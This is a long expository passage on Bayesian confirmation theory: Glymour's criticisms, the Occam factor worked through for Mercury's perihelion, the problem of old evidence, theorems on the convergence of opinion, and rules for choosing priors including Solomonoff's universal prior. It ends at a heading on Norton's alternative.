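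Glymour accepts that Bayesians can at least explain why scientists choosing among known rivals want observations on which the rivals disagree, and why they look where they suspect a theory might break down. Aristotelians had long held that the heavens and the Earth obey different laws, so a seventeenth-century theory that applied the same laws to both needed evidence from both.

Glymour is less satisfied with the Bayesian account when a theory has several independent parts. Kepler's first two laws describe how any one planet moves, while the third relates the periods and distances of any two. Observations of Mars alone might therefore test the first two laws, but not the third. A Bayesian can describe someone for whom data on Mars change the probabilities of the first two laws but not that of the third. Glymour replies that this merely restates the judgement, and asks whether people with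 other priors would have been equally rational to treat Mars as a test of the third law and not of the first. Coherence rules out part of this, because if the first law entails the observations, and nobody was certain of them beforehand, they must raise its probability. But Glymour is right about the third law, since coherence permits the same data to raise or lower its probability by an amount that depends on the priors.

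### The Occam factor

Galileo's notes from an experiment of 1608 record seven distances that a ball flew after rolling down a slope from different heights. A quadratic law fits them well. A sixth-degree polynomial has seven adjustable coefficients, so it can pass exactly through all seven points, but its predictions for greater heights are absurd. Physicists prefer the quadratic even though it fits less well. Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, argue that Bayes' theorem explains why.

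An equation with adjustable coefficients is really a family of hypotheses, one for each setting. Its likelihood is an average over the family, weighted by the prior for the settings. Most settings of a very flexible equation fit the data badly, and they drag the average down. The physicist David MacKay, in remarks published in *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), writes the average as a product:

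average likelihood = best-fit likelihood × Occam factor

The Occam factor is named after William of Ockham, the medieval philosopher associated with the advice to prefer simple explanations. Nuclear TALENT's *Bayesian model selection* explains that the penalty arises because the prior usually allows a parameter a much wider range than the data do. The factor is roughly the range allowed by the data divided by the range allowed by the prior. If a parameter could have been anywhere between 0 and 100, and the data confine it to an interval of width 5, the factor is about 0.05. The model's best fit would then have to be 20 times better than that of a rival without the parameter for the data to support the two equally.

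Jefferys and Berger work this out for Mercury. The perihelion, the point of the orbit nearest the Sun, advances by 5,599 seconds of arc a century as seen from the Earth (there are 3,600 seconds of arc in a degree). The slow wobble of the Earth's axis accounts for 5,025 of them and the pull of the other planets for 531, which leaves 43 unexplained. Newtonians suggested an undiscovered planet (Vulcan), a ring of matter around the Sun, a slightly flattened Sun, or an exponent in the law of gravitation that was not exactly 2. Each suggestion included a quantity that its supporters could adjust to fit the 43 seconds. Einstein derived an advance of about 43 seconds from general relativity, which had no such quantity to adjust.

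Jefferys and Berger use an observed value of 41.6 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2.0. They found the measurement in a 1921 paper by the astronomer Charles Lane Poor, who was arguing against relativity and gave the theory's prediction as 42.9. If relativity is true, measurements should follow a bell curve centred on 42.9, and the height of that curve at 41.6 (the probability density) is 0.16.

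The adjustable Newtonian theory needs a prior for the unexplained motion. Jefferys and Berger centre a bell curve on zero, because Newton's theory was well established and a large departure from it was less believable than a small one. They give the curve a standard deviation of 50, because a much larger effect would have shown up in the orbits of Venus, the Earth and Mars. Measurement error raises the standard deviation to 50.04. The curve's height at 41.6, which is the theory's average likelihood, is only 0.0056. The ratio of the two theories' average likelihoods, called the Bayes factor, is 28.6 in favour of Einstein. Someone who had thought relativity a tenth as probable as its rival should now think it nearly three times as probable.

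With its free quantity set to exactly 41.6, the adjustable theory gives the measurement a density of 0.20, slightly better than relativity's 0.16. It still loses because its Occam factor is 0.0056 divided by 0.20, or about 0.028, which far outweighs this small advantage in fit.

The standard deviation of 50 looks arbitrary, so Jefferys and Berger tried every other value. No bell curve centred on zero brings the Bayes factor below 27.76, and no prior of any shape brings it below about 15 if it is symmetric about zero and declines on both sides. If a rival theory could only push the perihelion forward, all its probability would lie on one side of zero, its density at 41.6 would double, and the factor of 28.6 would drop to about 14. A very narrow prior centred on 41.6, chosen after the measurement, would put the adjustable theory slightly ahead. A standard deviation of 500 would raise the factor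 to about 200, even though the measurement and the best fit would be the same. So the evidence favours Einstein on any prior that a Newtonian could reasonably have defended before seeing the measurement, but how strongly depends on the prior chosen.

### Where chosen priors come in

Falsification needs no particular prior, because a likelihood of 0 gives everybody a posterior of 0. The reward for risky predictions also needs no particular prior when there are only two theories and each fixes its own likelihoods. The value of varied evidence depends on which rivals a person takes seriously, and the Occam factor depends on a prior for every adjustable quantity. Any further preference for simplicity has to come from priors for the theories themselves, and Bayesians have found it hard to say what these should be.

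In 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys (not the Jefferys of the Mercury calculation) proposed giving higher priors to laws with fewer adjustable parameters. Glymour notes that a later version by Jeffreys gave the same prior to all laws with the same number of parameters, and since there are infinitely many of these, each prior has to be zero. Other versions avoid this problem, but Glymour thinks they are unreasonable too, because very few simple relations between measured quantities have survived continued investigation. Kepler's laws, for instance, turned out to be approximations.

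The philosopher Mary Hesse tried a different restriction, that people should expect new cases to resemble old ones. If two data points lie on a straight line, a third should probably lie on it as well. Glymour answers that the same two points also lie on a curve of the form y = a + bx². By Hesse's rule the third point should probably lie on that curve too, so two incompatible outcomes would each have a probability above one half.

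When two hypotheses fit all the observations so far equally well, only their priors can separate them. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The green emeralds found so far are equally probable whether all emeralds are green or all are grue. Roger Rosenkrantz, in *Why Glymour Is a Bayesian*, replies that our background knowledge makes it very improbable that emeralds will change colour all at once. That prior is sensible, but it, rather than the observed emeralds, decides between the hypotheses. *Bayesianism and Simplicity*, a philosophy dissertation, accepts that nothing in the Bayesian formalism favours simple theories, and doubts that a theory of confirmation ought to favour them.

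### Bold theories or probable ones

Popper thought that scientists should aim for theories with a great deal of content, which are improbable and easy to test, rather than for probable ones. A theory that claims more can be wrong in more ways. "All planets move in ellipses" cannot be more probable than "Mars moves in an ellipse", which cannot be more probable than "Mars moves". Someone who wanted high probability above all would therefore settle for "Mars moves".

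The physicist David Deutsch, who follows Popper, adds that the quality science seeks in a theory cannot be its probability. "Nuclear fusion powers the Sun" explains why the Sun shines, but its negation explains nothing. If the theory has an amount q of the quality science seeks, its negation therefore has none, whereas if the theory has probability q, its negation must have probability 1 − q. Deutsch also points out that physicists expect to replace their best fundamental theories one day. They therefore believe that those theories are false in some respect, yet regard them as their deepest knowledge.

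Rosenkrantz replies to Popper that Bayesians can compare theories by their probabilities and still agree that the goal of inquiry is to get closer to the truth. He borrows a phrase from the statistician I. J. Good, who said that the best theories are "improbably accurate". Evidence can raise the probability of a bold theory much more than that of a safe one. Suppose a bold theory has a prior of 0.01 and entails an observation whose total probability was only 0.02. If the observation occurs, the theory's probability rises to 0.5. "Mars moves" was almost certain beforehand, so evidence can barely raise its probability.

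Popper had also argued that simple laws must be less probable than complicated ones, since a straight line is just a quadratic curve in which one coefficient is zero. Rosenkrantz replies that one should compare the hypothesis that the coefficient is zero with the hypothesis that it is not, and that the first can be more probable. He also objects to Popper's requirement that any change in a theory increase its content. That requirement would rule out every complication, however much it improved the fit. But Kepler was right to replace circles with ellipses, which are slightly more complicated and vastly more accurate. Average likelihoods let one weigh the gain in accuracy against the loss of content.

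This refutes the charge that a Bayesian must prefer timid theories, but it leaves much of Deutsch's argument unanswered. Glymour observes that a theory can never be more probable than the whole set of its observable consequences. A person who cared only about probability would accept the consequences and do without the theory. The usual answer is that theories explain things, which lists of observations don't do. That is a good reason to want theories, but it doesn't follow from Bayes' theorem.

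### Needlessly complicated theories

Glymour's next objection concerns theories that any scientist would dismiss as needlessly complicated. One example is Newtonian mechanics with "force" replaced throughout by the sum of two new quantities, "gorce" and "morce", that nobody can measure separately. Glymour calls the result a deoccamised theory. It entails the same observations as the original, so each success multiplies the probability of both theories by the same factor. The Occam factor doesn't favour the original either, as long as the prior for the sum is the same as the old prior for force. The data depend only on the sum, so the average likelihood is then the same for both theories.

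Rosenkrantz argues that if the new theory merely renames force, it makes the same claims as the old one and should have the same support. He also rejects the demand that a good test should determine every quantity separately. When Newton tested his law of gravitation on the Moon, he could work out only the product of the gravitational constant and the Earth's mass, but the test was still a triumph. But someone who claims that gorce and morce are two distinct things in nature is adding a hypothesis. Such hypotheses are sometimes fruitful, as when Einstein divided a body's energy into rest energy and energy of motion. Glymour himself grants that pure deoccamisation may never happen in science.

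An additional hypothesis can also be irrelevant. Let H be general relativity, with a prior of 0.2, and let K be the unrelated claim that there was once life on Mars, with a prior of 0.5. Suppose H entails the evidence E, and P(E) is 0.4. Learning E raises the probability of H from 0.2 to 0.5 and that of "H and K" from 0.1 to 0.25. Both grow by a factor of 2.5, so if support means the ratio of posterior to prior, E supports "H and K" as strongly as it supports H alone.

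Rosenkrantz therefore measures support by the difference between posterior and prior, which is 0.3 for H and 0.15 for the pair. When H entails the evidence, the pair's support equals H's support multiplied by the probability of K given H, so adding a less plausible K reduces support more. K stays at 0.5, so the evidence does not support the claim that there is life on Mars. The theorem fixes all of these probabilities, but people must decide on other grounds whether to call the ratio or the difference "support".

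### Evidence that everyone already knew

The calculation about Mercury conceals a difficulty that Glymour made famous in 1980. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier identified the anomaly in 1859, and Einstein did not derive it from his theory until 1915, by which time astronomers had accepted it for decades. If a person is already certain of E, then P(E) is 1. The probability of E given any hypothesis is also 1, and the theorem reduces to:

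P(H|E) = 1 × P(H) / 1 = P(H)

Evidence that was already almost certain also gives a theory little support. If P(E) is 0.99, E can raise the probability of a theory that entails it by at most a factor of 1/0.99, or about 1 per cent. By this calculation, Mercury's orbit, which was already known, gave general relativity almost no support. But according to Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, practically all physicists regard it as the most powerful of the theory's three early tests, ahead of the bending of starlight by the Sun. Copernicus also relied on observations that went back many centuries, and Newton argued for gravitation from laws that Kepler had already published.

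Bayesians can reply that E's support for H depends on how much E would raise the probability of H for someone who did not yet know E. This is natural for coins, where a statistician who has seen two heads and a tail still uses the probability that this result had before the tosses. Jefferys and Berger reasoned the same way when they chose their Newtonian prior as if nobody had measured the anomaly.

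Glymour doubts that the question has a definite answer for Mercury. Le Verrier, and Simon Newcomb around 1890, had approximated an infinite series by its first terms without proving that it converged, so the whole anomaly might have been a mathematical error. Eric Doolittle removed that worry in 1912 with a different method. Belief in the anomaly grew over half a century, and it is not obvious which earlier degree of belief a physicist in 1915 should have used. Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, adds that the evidence may be so entangled with a scientist's other knowledge that it is unclear what removing it would involve, and that without it perhaps nobody would have thought of the theory.

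William Jefferys, the astronomer who worked on the Mercury calculation, considers the whole problem of old evidence a mistake in notation. In *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, Jefferys (2007) imagines only two theories, one entailing an anomaly in Mercury's orbit and the other entailing none. The anomaly therefore refutes the second theory, no matter when it was observed. But if each theory has a prior of one half, Glymour's calculation leaves both at one half.

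Jefferys traces the error to the equation P(E) = 1. Only someone who has already taken E into account is certain of it, so the equation should read P(E|E) = 1, and the prior should be P(H|E), which already reflects the evidence. On this analysis, Glymour has proved only that nobody may count the same evidence twice. To find out what E contributes, one must start from a prior that leaves it out. Jefferys imagines a friend, Tom, who has never heard of the Mercury anomaly. Tom chooses his priors, learns of the anomaly and conditionalises in the usual way. He now has the same knowledge as Glymour, so the two ought to agree.

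Statisticians do work like this, and Jefferys reports, in the comments on a blog post by the philosopher Deborah Mayo, that none of the leading Bayesian statisticians he has discussed Glymour's argument with accepts it. Mayo was not persuaded. In *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (2017), she argues that if probability measures a person's uncertainty, any fact the person knows must have a probability of 1. Jefferys avoids this because he treats probability as a timeless relation between propositions, similar to entailment. His answer therefore works for objective Bayesians but not for subjective Bayesians, for whom P(E) is how strongly someone believes E. He also admits that it may be difficult to choose a prior without taking E into account, which was Glymour's objection to the counterfactual reply.

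Other philosophers have looked for something that Einstein did learn in 1915. He had known about Mercury's anomaly for years, but had only just discovered that his theory entailed it. Glymour had considered this idea, and Daniel Garber developed it in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983). An ideal Bayesian is certain of every logical truth and so could never make such a discovery. Garber relaxed this requirement and allowed people to be unsure whether H entails E. He proved that, for some coherent degrees of belief, learning of the entailment raises the probability of H, but he did not say when a scientist ought to have such degrees of belief.

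Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, proposed to fill the gap with the condition that finding out that H entails either E or its opposite, without yet knowing which, should not make H less probable. Suppose a physicist is certain of E and thinks the two entailments equally likely. If H turns out to entail the opposite of E, it is false and its probability drops to 0. The probability of H must therefore at least double if it turns out to entail E, or the average of the two cases would fall below the prior. John Earman pointed out the awkward consequence that no theory with a prior above one half could satisfy the condition.

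Sprenger combines Garber's idea with the counterfactual one. His probabilities are those of a scientist who understands the theories well but does not know the full record of observations. He assumes that if H is false, learning that H entails E does not change the probability of E. For example, if we know that Steven's employer has refused him leave for a skiing holiday, hearing him say that he would have bought a winter jacket for it does not change the probability that he will buy one. Sprenger also assumes a limit on how probable E can be if H is true but does not entail E.

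Suppose the scientist gives H a prior of 0.2 and thinks that, whether or not H is true, there is an even chance that it entails E. She gives E a probability of 0.1 if H is false. If H is true, she gives E a probability of 1 if the entailment holds and 0.3 if it does not. Learning E then raises her probability for H to 0.62, and discovering the entailment raises it to 0.71. If someone had designed the theory to yield E, the entailment would add nothing because it would not be a surprise. Arbital similarly says that supporters of a vague theory should state their predictions in advance, because otherwise they can make it fit whatever happens. This mattered less for Newton's laws, since anyone could derive Kepler's ellipses from them.

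Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson offered another solution of this type in 2015, which replaces entailment with the weaker claim that H satisfactorily explains E and assumes nothing about how certain E is. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that their solution and Sprenger's are either unsound or under-motivated. Howson rejects the whole approach. He objects that it is a mathematical truth that a theory entails some result, so on Garber's account a theory of gravity is supported by what is in effect a fact of arithmetic, whereas physicists say their evidence is the motion of Mercury. Einstein's derivation certainly made people more confident in relativity, but Howson remarks that a drug might also do that.

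Howson now favours Rosenkrantz's 1983 answer, which is close to Jefferys's. Mercury's motion was very probable if relativity was true and very improbable under its only rival, and this relation holds no matter when anyone learned of the motion. To accept this answer, Howson had to give up the subjective Bayesianism he had defended for decades. He wrote that Savage's version "must be accounted a failure" as a foundation for a logic of confirmation. Mayo explains the case without any priors. She thinks Mercury's motion was good evidence because astronomers had known about it for so long. All the earlier explanations were ad hoc and had failed severe tests, by which she means tests that would very probably have exposed an error if there was one.

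*The Problem of Old Evidence*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, blames the scientists and not the theory of confirmation. Before 1915, they wrongly judged the anomaly irrelevant to Einstein's theory, which amounts to a likelihood ratio of 1, and they corrected the ratio when they understood the theory better. This description is fair, and anyone who accepts it can keep the Bayes factor of 28.6. But correcting a likelihood is not conditionalisation, which is a rule for changing beliefs on learning that E is true. Einstein discovered what his own theory implied.

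## Whether evidence outweighs the starting opinion

Bayesians often answer the complaint about arbitrary priors by pointing out that evidence accumulates. Suppose two researchers disagree about how often a new treatment works. Both use a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over success rates between 0 and 1. Its two parameters act like counts of successes and failures already seen. The pessimist starts with Beta(2,8), as if she had seen 2 successes and 8 failures, and expects a success rate of 0.20. The optimist starts with Beta(8,2) and expects 0.80. To conditionalise on a trial, each adds the new successes and failures to the old counts. After 6 successes and 4 failures, the pessimist has Beta(8,12) and expects a success rate of 0.40.

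| Results | Pessimist's mean | Optimist's mean |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 6 successes in 10 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 60 successes in 100 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 600 successes in 1,000 | 0.596 | 0.602 |

After n trials the two means differ by 6/(10 + n), whatever the results were. Each prior has the weight of only ten trials, so a thousand real trials outweigh it. But the axioms of probability do not limit that weight. With Beta(200,800) and Beta(800,200), the researchers would again begin at 0.20 and 0.80, but after 600 successes in 1,000 trials they would still be at 0.40 and 0.70. To come within 0.01 of each other they would need 59,000 trials instead of 590. However many trials are run, some pair of coherent priors will disagree at the end almost as much as at the start. And a researcher who gave zero probability to every rate above 0.5 would never reach 0.6, because her posterior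 would concentrate just below 0.5.

### The convergence theorems

Mathematicians have proved several general results about when evidence overcomes differences in starting opinion. Savage published one of the simplest in 1954. It concerns a list of hypotheses, one of them true, and a series of independent observations. As *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* explains, each hypothesis must specify the likelihood of every outcome, and no two may agree on all these likelihoods. If a person gives the true hypothesis a prior above zero, then as observations accumulate, the probability that her posterior for it exceeds any given level short of certainty, such as 0.99, approaches 1.

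The reason is the same repeated multiplication that could let Galileo overcome odds of a million to one. It works even when single observations point both ways. If a coin lands heads either 60 or 40 per cent of the time, and the truth is 60 per cent, 100 tosses will produce about 60 heads and 40 tails, which together multiply the odds in favour of the true hypothesis by about 3,300. Two people with different priors will both approach the truth, and therefore each other, provided they agree on the likelihoods and the hypotheses make different predictions. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, the philosopher Gordon Belot (2013) points out that tossing a coin can reveal its bias but not whether it is a nickel or a dime.

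In 1948 the mathematician Joseph Doob proved a more general theorem, which covers quantities with a continuous range of values, such as a success rate. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) describes the result: the posterior will concentrate ever more closely around the true value, except perhaps for a set of values to which the prior gave a total probability of 0. With a coin, this will happen if the prior gives some probability to every interval around the true value, however short. Both of the researchers' Beta priors meet this condition, but the prior that stops at 0.5 does not if the true rate is 0.6.

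In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about when someone will be certain that her probabilities and another person's will converge. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, by Nielsen and Stewart, sets out its conditions. Both people receive the same growing stream of evidence, which eventually settles every question they are considering. If the first person gives probability 0 to every event that the second does, she will be certain (assign probability 1) that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event will shrink towards zero. If the second also gives probability 0 to every event that the first does, both will be certain of this. The theorem does not require independent observations or a list of hypotheses.

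*Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (Gaifman and Snir, 1982) brought the result closer to scientific theories by attaching probabilities to sentences. Its language contains arithmetic and terms for observable properties, so it can express laws that use "all" and "some". If the evidence would eventually distinguish any two possible worlds, then with probability 1 a person's probabilities approach 1 for every true sentence and 0 for every false one. People who give probability 0 to the same sentences will also come to agree.

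### How much agreement the theorems assume

The condition about zeros is stricter than it looks. Suppose Ruth is certain that a coin is fair, while Sam spreads his probability evenly over all possible biases. Ruth gives probability 1 to the claim that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly one half, and Sam gives it 0 because one half is a single point among infinitely many. If the coin is in fact fair, Sam's forecast for the next toss will approach Ruth's, but they will never agree about the long-run frequency. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition about zeros is essentially necessary for full agreement.

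Agreement about the next observation, which mathematicians call weak merging, requires less. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) presents such results as an answer to the objection that Bayesians leave the choice of prior open, because agreement between people is arguably the best available proxy for objectivity. However, its theorem covers only priors that are already sufficiently close.

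If Sam instead gives half his probability to exact fairness and spreads the other half evenly, he should expect, with equal probability, either that the coin is fair and he will come to agree with Ruth completely, or that it is not and they will end up certain of opposite things about the long-run frequency. Nielsen and Stewart prove more generally that a person whose prior fails the condition about zeros is certain that she and the other person will either reach consensus or polarise as far as possible.

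They also deny that rationality requires people to meet the condition. When there are enough possibilities, everyone has to give some of them probability 0, and no principle determines which. The condition also doesn't measure how far apart two people's opinions are. Two people can meet it if one gives a hypothesis probability 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, but not if one gives it one in a million and the other gives it 0. The philosopher John Earman has suggested that shared decisions about what to rule out may help to define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that the theorem is then not evidence that scientific communities reach agreement, because the definition already includes much of that agreement.

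People who rule out nothing can still diverge in their opinions after a finite amount of evidence, like the two scientists whose shared prior of 0.2 became 0.14 for one and 0.38 for the other. Nielsen and Stewart show that this can also happen to people who already disagree. In their example, two experts forecasting an election learn whom each party has nominated. The first expert thinks one party has chosen its weaker candidate, so she lowers her probability that the party will win from 5/12 to 1/3. The second thinks the same party has chosen its stronger candidate, so he raises his from 7/12 to 2/3.

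Psychologists found a similar pattern in 1979, when people on both sides of the death-penalty debate read the same conflicting studies and became more confident of their original views. Two psychologists later claimed that no sensible rule for weighing evidence could produce this behaviour. The election example refutes that claim, but it does not show that the people in the experiment reasoned as the experts did.

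*Convergence of opinions* (2023) proves a theorem that does not depend on what either forecaster is certain of. Either the two forecasters' predictions converge, or a gambler can discredit at least one of them by betting successfully against that person's forecasts. If the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, a gambler can keep winning from Ruth at her even odds. The theorem gives people a reason to take persistent disagreement seriously even if they have no prior of their own, but it does not establish how soon the loser's fault will become obvious.

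### Infinitely many unknowns

A coin has one unknown probability and a die has five, since the sixth follows from the others. Evidence may not correct the starting opinion when an observation can have infinitely many outcomes, as when someone counts the attempts needed to get a first success. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, the count follows a geometric distribution. Someone who doesn't know this has to estimate a separate probability for every positive integer. In 1963, David Freedman constructed a prior for this problem that gave positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution. Diaconis and Freedman report that the posterior still converges on a geometric distribution with success probability 3/4, so more data makes someone who starts with this prior more confident of the wrong answer.

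This is possible because a neighbourhood here restricts the probabilities of only finitely many integers. Two distributions may nearly agree about the numbers from 1 to 100 and differ wildly about larger ones, and a big enough sample will include larger ones. Freedman later proved that such failures are the rule, in the sense that most combinations of a prior and a true distribution lead to the wrong answer. (The sense of "most" comes from topology, and Belot uses the same one in an argument discussed below.)

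Bayesians replied that nobody would use a prior like Freedman's, so he and Persi Diaconis looked at methods that practising Bayesians had recommended. In one problem, a scientist repeatedly measures a quantity, knowing only that the errors are distributed symmetrically. She uses a bell-shaped prior for the quantity and a Dirichlet prior, a common choice for unknown distributions, for the errors. If the true error curve has a particular shape with three peaks, her estimate does not converge on the true value. In large samples, it is close to a fixed distance above that value about half the time and close to the same distance below it the other half. The average or median of the measurements would have converged on the true value.

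The statistician Andrew Barron, in a comment printed with Diaconis and Freedman's paper, blamed the Dirichlet prior, which he considered a poor choice for this problem. Freedman also found a family of priors that converge on the truth for every distribution on the integers, and showed that any prior can be approximated as closely as one likes by a member of this family. The failures are therefore avoidable, but spreading one's belief widely isn't enough to avoid them, and a person also has to know some mathematics about the prior.

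Freedman (1999) concluded in *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters* that data swamp the prior only when the sample is large relative to the number of unknowns. In a smooth model with a few unknowns and a large sample, a range that a Bayesian thinks 95 per cent probable will contain the truth in about 95 per cent of repeated studies. With infinitely many unknowns, this can fail badly even when the estimates converge. Most of the trouble already appears when the number of unknowns grows as the square root of the sample size, as with 100 unknowns for a sample of 10,000.

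### Certainty about one's own success

Savage wrote that someone who observes enough relevant data is "almost certain to become highly convinced of the truth". Glymour's *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* objects that for a subjective Bayesian this "almost certain" is itself a degree of belief. Savage proved only that Bayesians are certain they will find the truth, which doesn't guarantee that they will, and Glymour calls this "hardly grounds for conversion". In an extreme case, a man who is certain that a coin has a one-third chance of landing heads is also certain that his opinion will match the truth in the long run, but he is wrong unless the chance is one third.

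Belot thinks this certainty is a defect in the Bayesian account of rationality. Imagine a lamp that is either on or off each second, and a Bayesian who has to judge whether it will eventually go off for good. No finite record settles the question. Belot calls her prior open-minded if, whatever she has seen so far, some further sequence of on and off seconds would bring her probability for "off for good" to at least one half and another would bring it below. An adversary can then leave the lamp off until her probability reaches one half, flash it until her probability falls below that level, and repeat this for ever. Her probability that the lamp will go off for good keeps returning to at least one half, although it never does go off for good.

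Belot proves that for an open-minded prior such sequences are typical in a topological sense. All the other sequences can be divided into a series of sets, each so thin that any finite record has a continuation that rules the whole set out. Yet the Bayesian's prior gives the typical sequences a total probability of 0. Belot acknowledges that other methods of answering the question also fail on typical sequences. But he objects that the Bayesian must be certain she won't fail for ever, while someone using another method can admit that she might.

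Belot argues that the sequences that defeat the Bayesian are ordinary hypotheses, not far-fetched sceptical scenarios, and that the evidence eventually refutes every false one. He also thinks it would be strange to forbid open-minded priors, since someone studying a possibly chaotic system could reasonably expect it to imitate regular behaviour for long stretches and never want to close the question. Forbidding them would not remove the difficulty either, because every Bayesian who forecasts snow day by day is certain that her forecasts will match the observed frequencies in the long run, and on topologically typical sequences they do not.

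The notion of typicality is easier to attack. Zaffora Blando, in *Pride and Probability*, gives an example in which the topological sense conflicts with the ordinary one. If someone tosses a fair coin for ever, the frequency of heads will approach one half with probability 1, but the sequences in which it does so form a topologically negligible set. By Belot's standard, anyone who is sure that a fair coin will come up heads half the time in the long run is sure of an atypical outcome. That is a strong reason not to read "typical" as "what we should expect", but it doesn't answer the complaint that a Bayesian has to give her own permanent failure a probability of exactly 0.

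Adam Elga's *Bayesian Humility* (2016) answers that complaint by giving up countable additivity, the axiom that extends the addition rule for probabilities to infinitely many incompatible possibilities, which de Finetti never accepted. A Bayesian who gives up the axiom can be as humble as she likes about her long-run prospects. But the standard convergence theorems depend on it, so she can no longer use them to reassure anyone worried about her prior.

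In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015), Simon Huttegger argues that Belot's concerns largely disappear if we consider large but finite numbers of observations. No scientist will watch the lamp for ever, and a Bayesian can assign some probability to still being wrong after a million seconds. This seems right as a defence of Bayesian modesty, but it also changes what Bayesians can promise. A scientist with a finite sample needs to know how much her prior still matters, and she cannot work that out from a guarantee about the limit.

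Zaffora Blando keeps the Bayesian framework as it is and asks which questions cause the trouble. Convergence is typical in both senses for several classes of questions whose answers are nearly continuous, which roughly means that a long enough record nearly settles them. Every sufficiently complex class contains some questions like the lamp.

### Rules for choosing a prior

Objective Bayesians try to avoid the problem by fixing the prior at the outset. One way is to use the principle of indifference, which spreads probability evenly over the possibilities, but the result depends on how those possibilities are described. If someone who knows nothing about the treatment spreads her probability evenly over its success rate p, from 0 to 1, the chance that p is below 0.5 is one half. She could instead spread it evenly over p², the probability that two patients both recover. The chance that p is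 below 0.5 is then the chance that p² is below 0.25, which is one quarter. She knows equally little in both cases, so she cannot use the principle to choose between the two descriptions.

Even plentiful data may not correct the errors a flat prior introduces. Diaconis and Freedman (1998), in *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, studied the problem of predicting a measurement from an endless list of yes-or-no facts about each subject. The estimates converged on the truth, whatever it was, when the priors for the unknown relationship were bell-shaped, but generally failed to converge when the priors were flat.

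In 1946 Jeffreys proposed a rule for choosing a prior that doesn't depend on how the unknown quantity is expressed. It sets the prior density in proportion to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data are expected to distinguish neighbouring values of that quantity. For a success rate p in a fixed number of trials, the density is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is Beta(½,½). Six successes in ten trials then give a posterior mean of 6.5/11, or 0.591. Someone who works with p² instead of p will get an equivalent prior and the same conclusions.

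However, Fisher information depends on the design of the experiment. Suppose the researcher had planned to continue until the sixth success, which came with the tenth patient. Jeffreys's rule now makes the prior density proportional to 1/(p√(1 − p)), and the posterior mean is 6/10.5, or 0.571. The treatment, patients and results are the same, and it is odd that her opinion of the treatment before the trial should depend on when she planned to stop.

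Jaynes preferred the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most even probability distribution that agrees with what one knows. Entropy measures that evenness. In his example, someone knows only that a die has averaged 4.5 over many throws, instead of the 3.5 expected from a fair die. The principle gives probabilities that rise steadily from 0.05 for a one to 0.35 for a six. This is a sensible way to use a known average without assuming anything else. But if she knows nothing at all, every possibility on her list gets the same probability, as under the principle of indifference, and the result depends on how she lists the possibilities.

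Carnap hoped to derive priors from the logical form of sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* uses Goodman's word "grue" to show the problem. "All emeralds are green" has the same form as "all emeralds are grue", and there is a different version of "grue" for every date on which the colour might switch. If form alone determines priors, all these hypotheses must have the same prior. No two of them can be true together, so their priors cannot add up to more than 1, and each must be 0 or extremely close to it.

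### Solomonoff's universal prior

In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior based on computer programs. A computer that can run any program receives random bits as input, and the prior probability of a sequence of data is the chance that the computer's output will begin with that sequence. A program of L bits contributes 2^−L to this probability, so each extra bit halves the contribution. Short programs can produce regular sequences, which therefore get much more probability than irregular ones. A program that prints "green" forever is usually shorter than one that also has to check the date, so this prior appears to solve the problem of the emeralds.

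Solomonoff's prior also satisfies the Blackwell–Dubins condition for a very wide range of processes. If a computable process generates the data, even partly by chance, the prior gives every event at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the process gives it. It therefore never gives probability 0 to something the process can produce. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), applies this reasoning to black ravens. If a mixture of hypotheses gives the true process positive weight, its forecasts will converge on those of the true process.

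The prior is not computable, so nobody can use it exactly. Any prior that covers every computable sequence has this problem, because for any computable method of forecasting the next bit, a short program can run the method and print the opposite of each forecast.

The other problem is that the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. A program for one machine will run on another if an interpreter of fixed length is added, so Solomonoff's followers say that the choice of machine matters only up to a constant. But if the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, changing machines can alter the relative weight of two hypotheses by a factor of 2^1000, a number with 302 digits. On a machine that has "grue" among its basic instructions, the program for grue emeralds may be shorter than the one for green emeralds. For any finite set of data, one can choose a machine that makes almost any forecast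 look natural.

Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that the choice of machine can have permanent effects when a forecaster also acts. They studied AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that uses such a prior to choose its actions. On a badly chosen machine, the agent starts out nearly certain that any departure from a particular course of action will lead to disaster, so it never tries anything else and never gets the evidence that would correct it. The convergence theorems do not help, because they cover only the evidence people receive.

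The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg argued in 2016 that choosing a machine is choosing a prior. Varying the machine gives the same set of priors as varying the positive weights assigned to all the processes that a computer can approximate. On his analysis, Solomonoff's theory does not justify a preference for simple hypotheses, since any of its hypotheses can count as simple on a suitable machine. The theory still provides a very broad list of hypotheses and guarantees convergence if the truth is on it.

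### Norton's alternative

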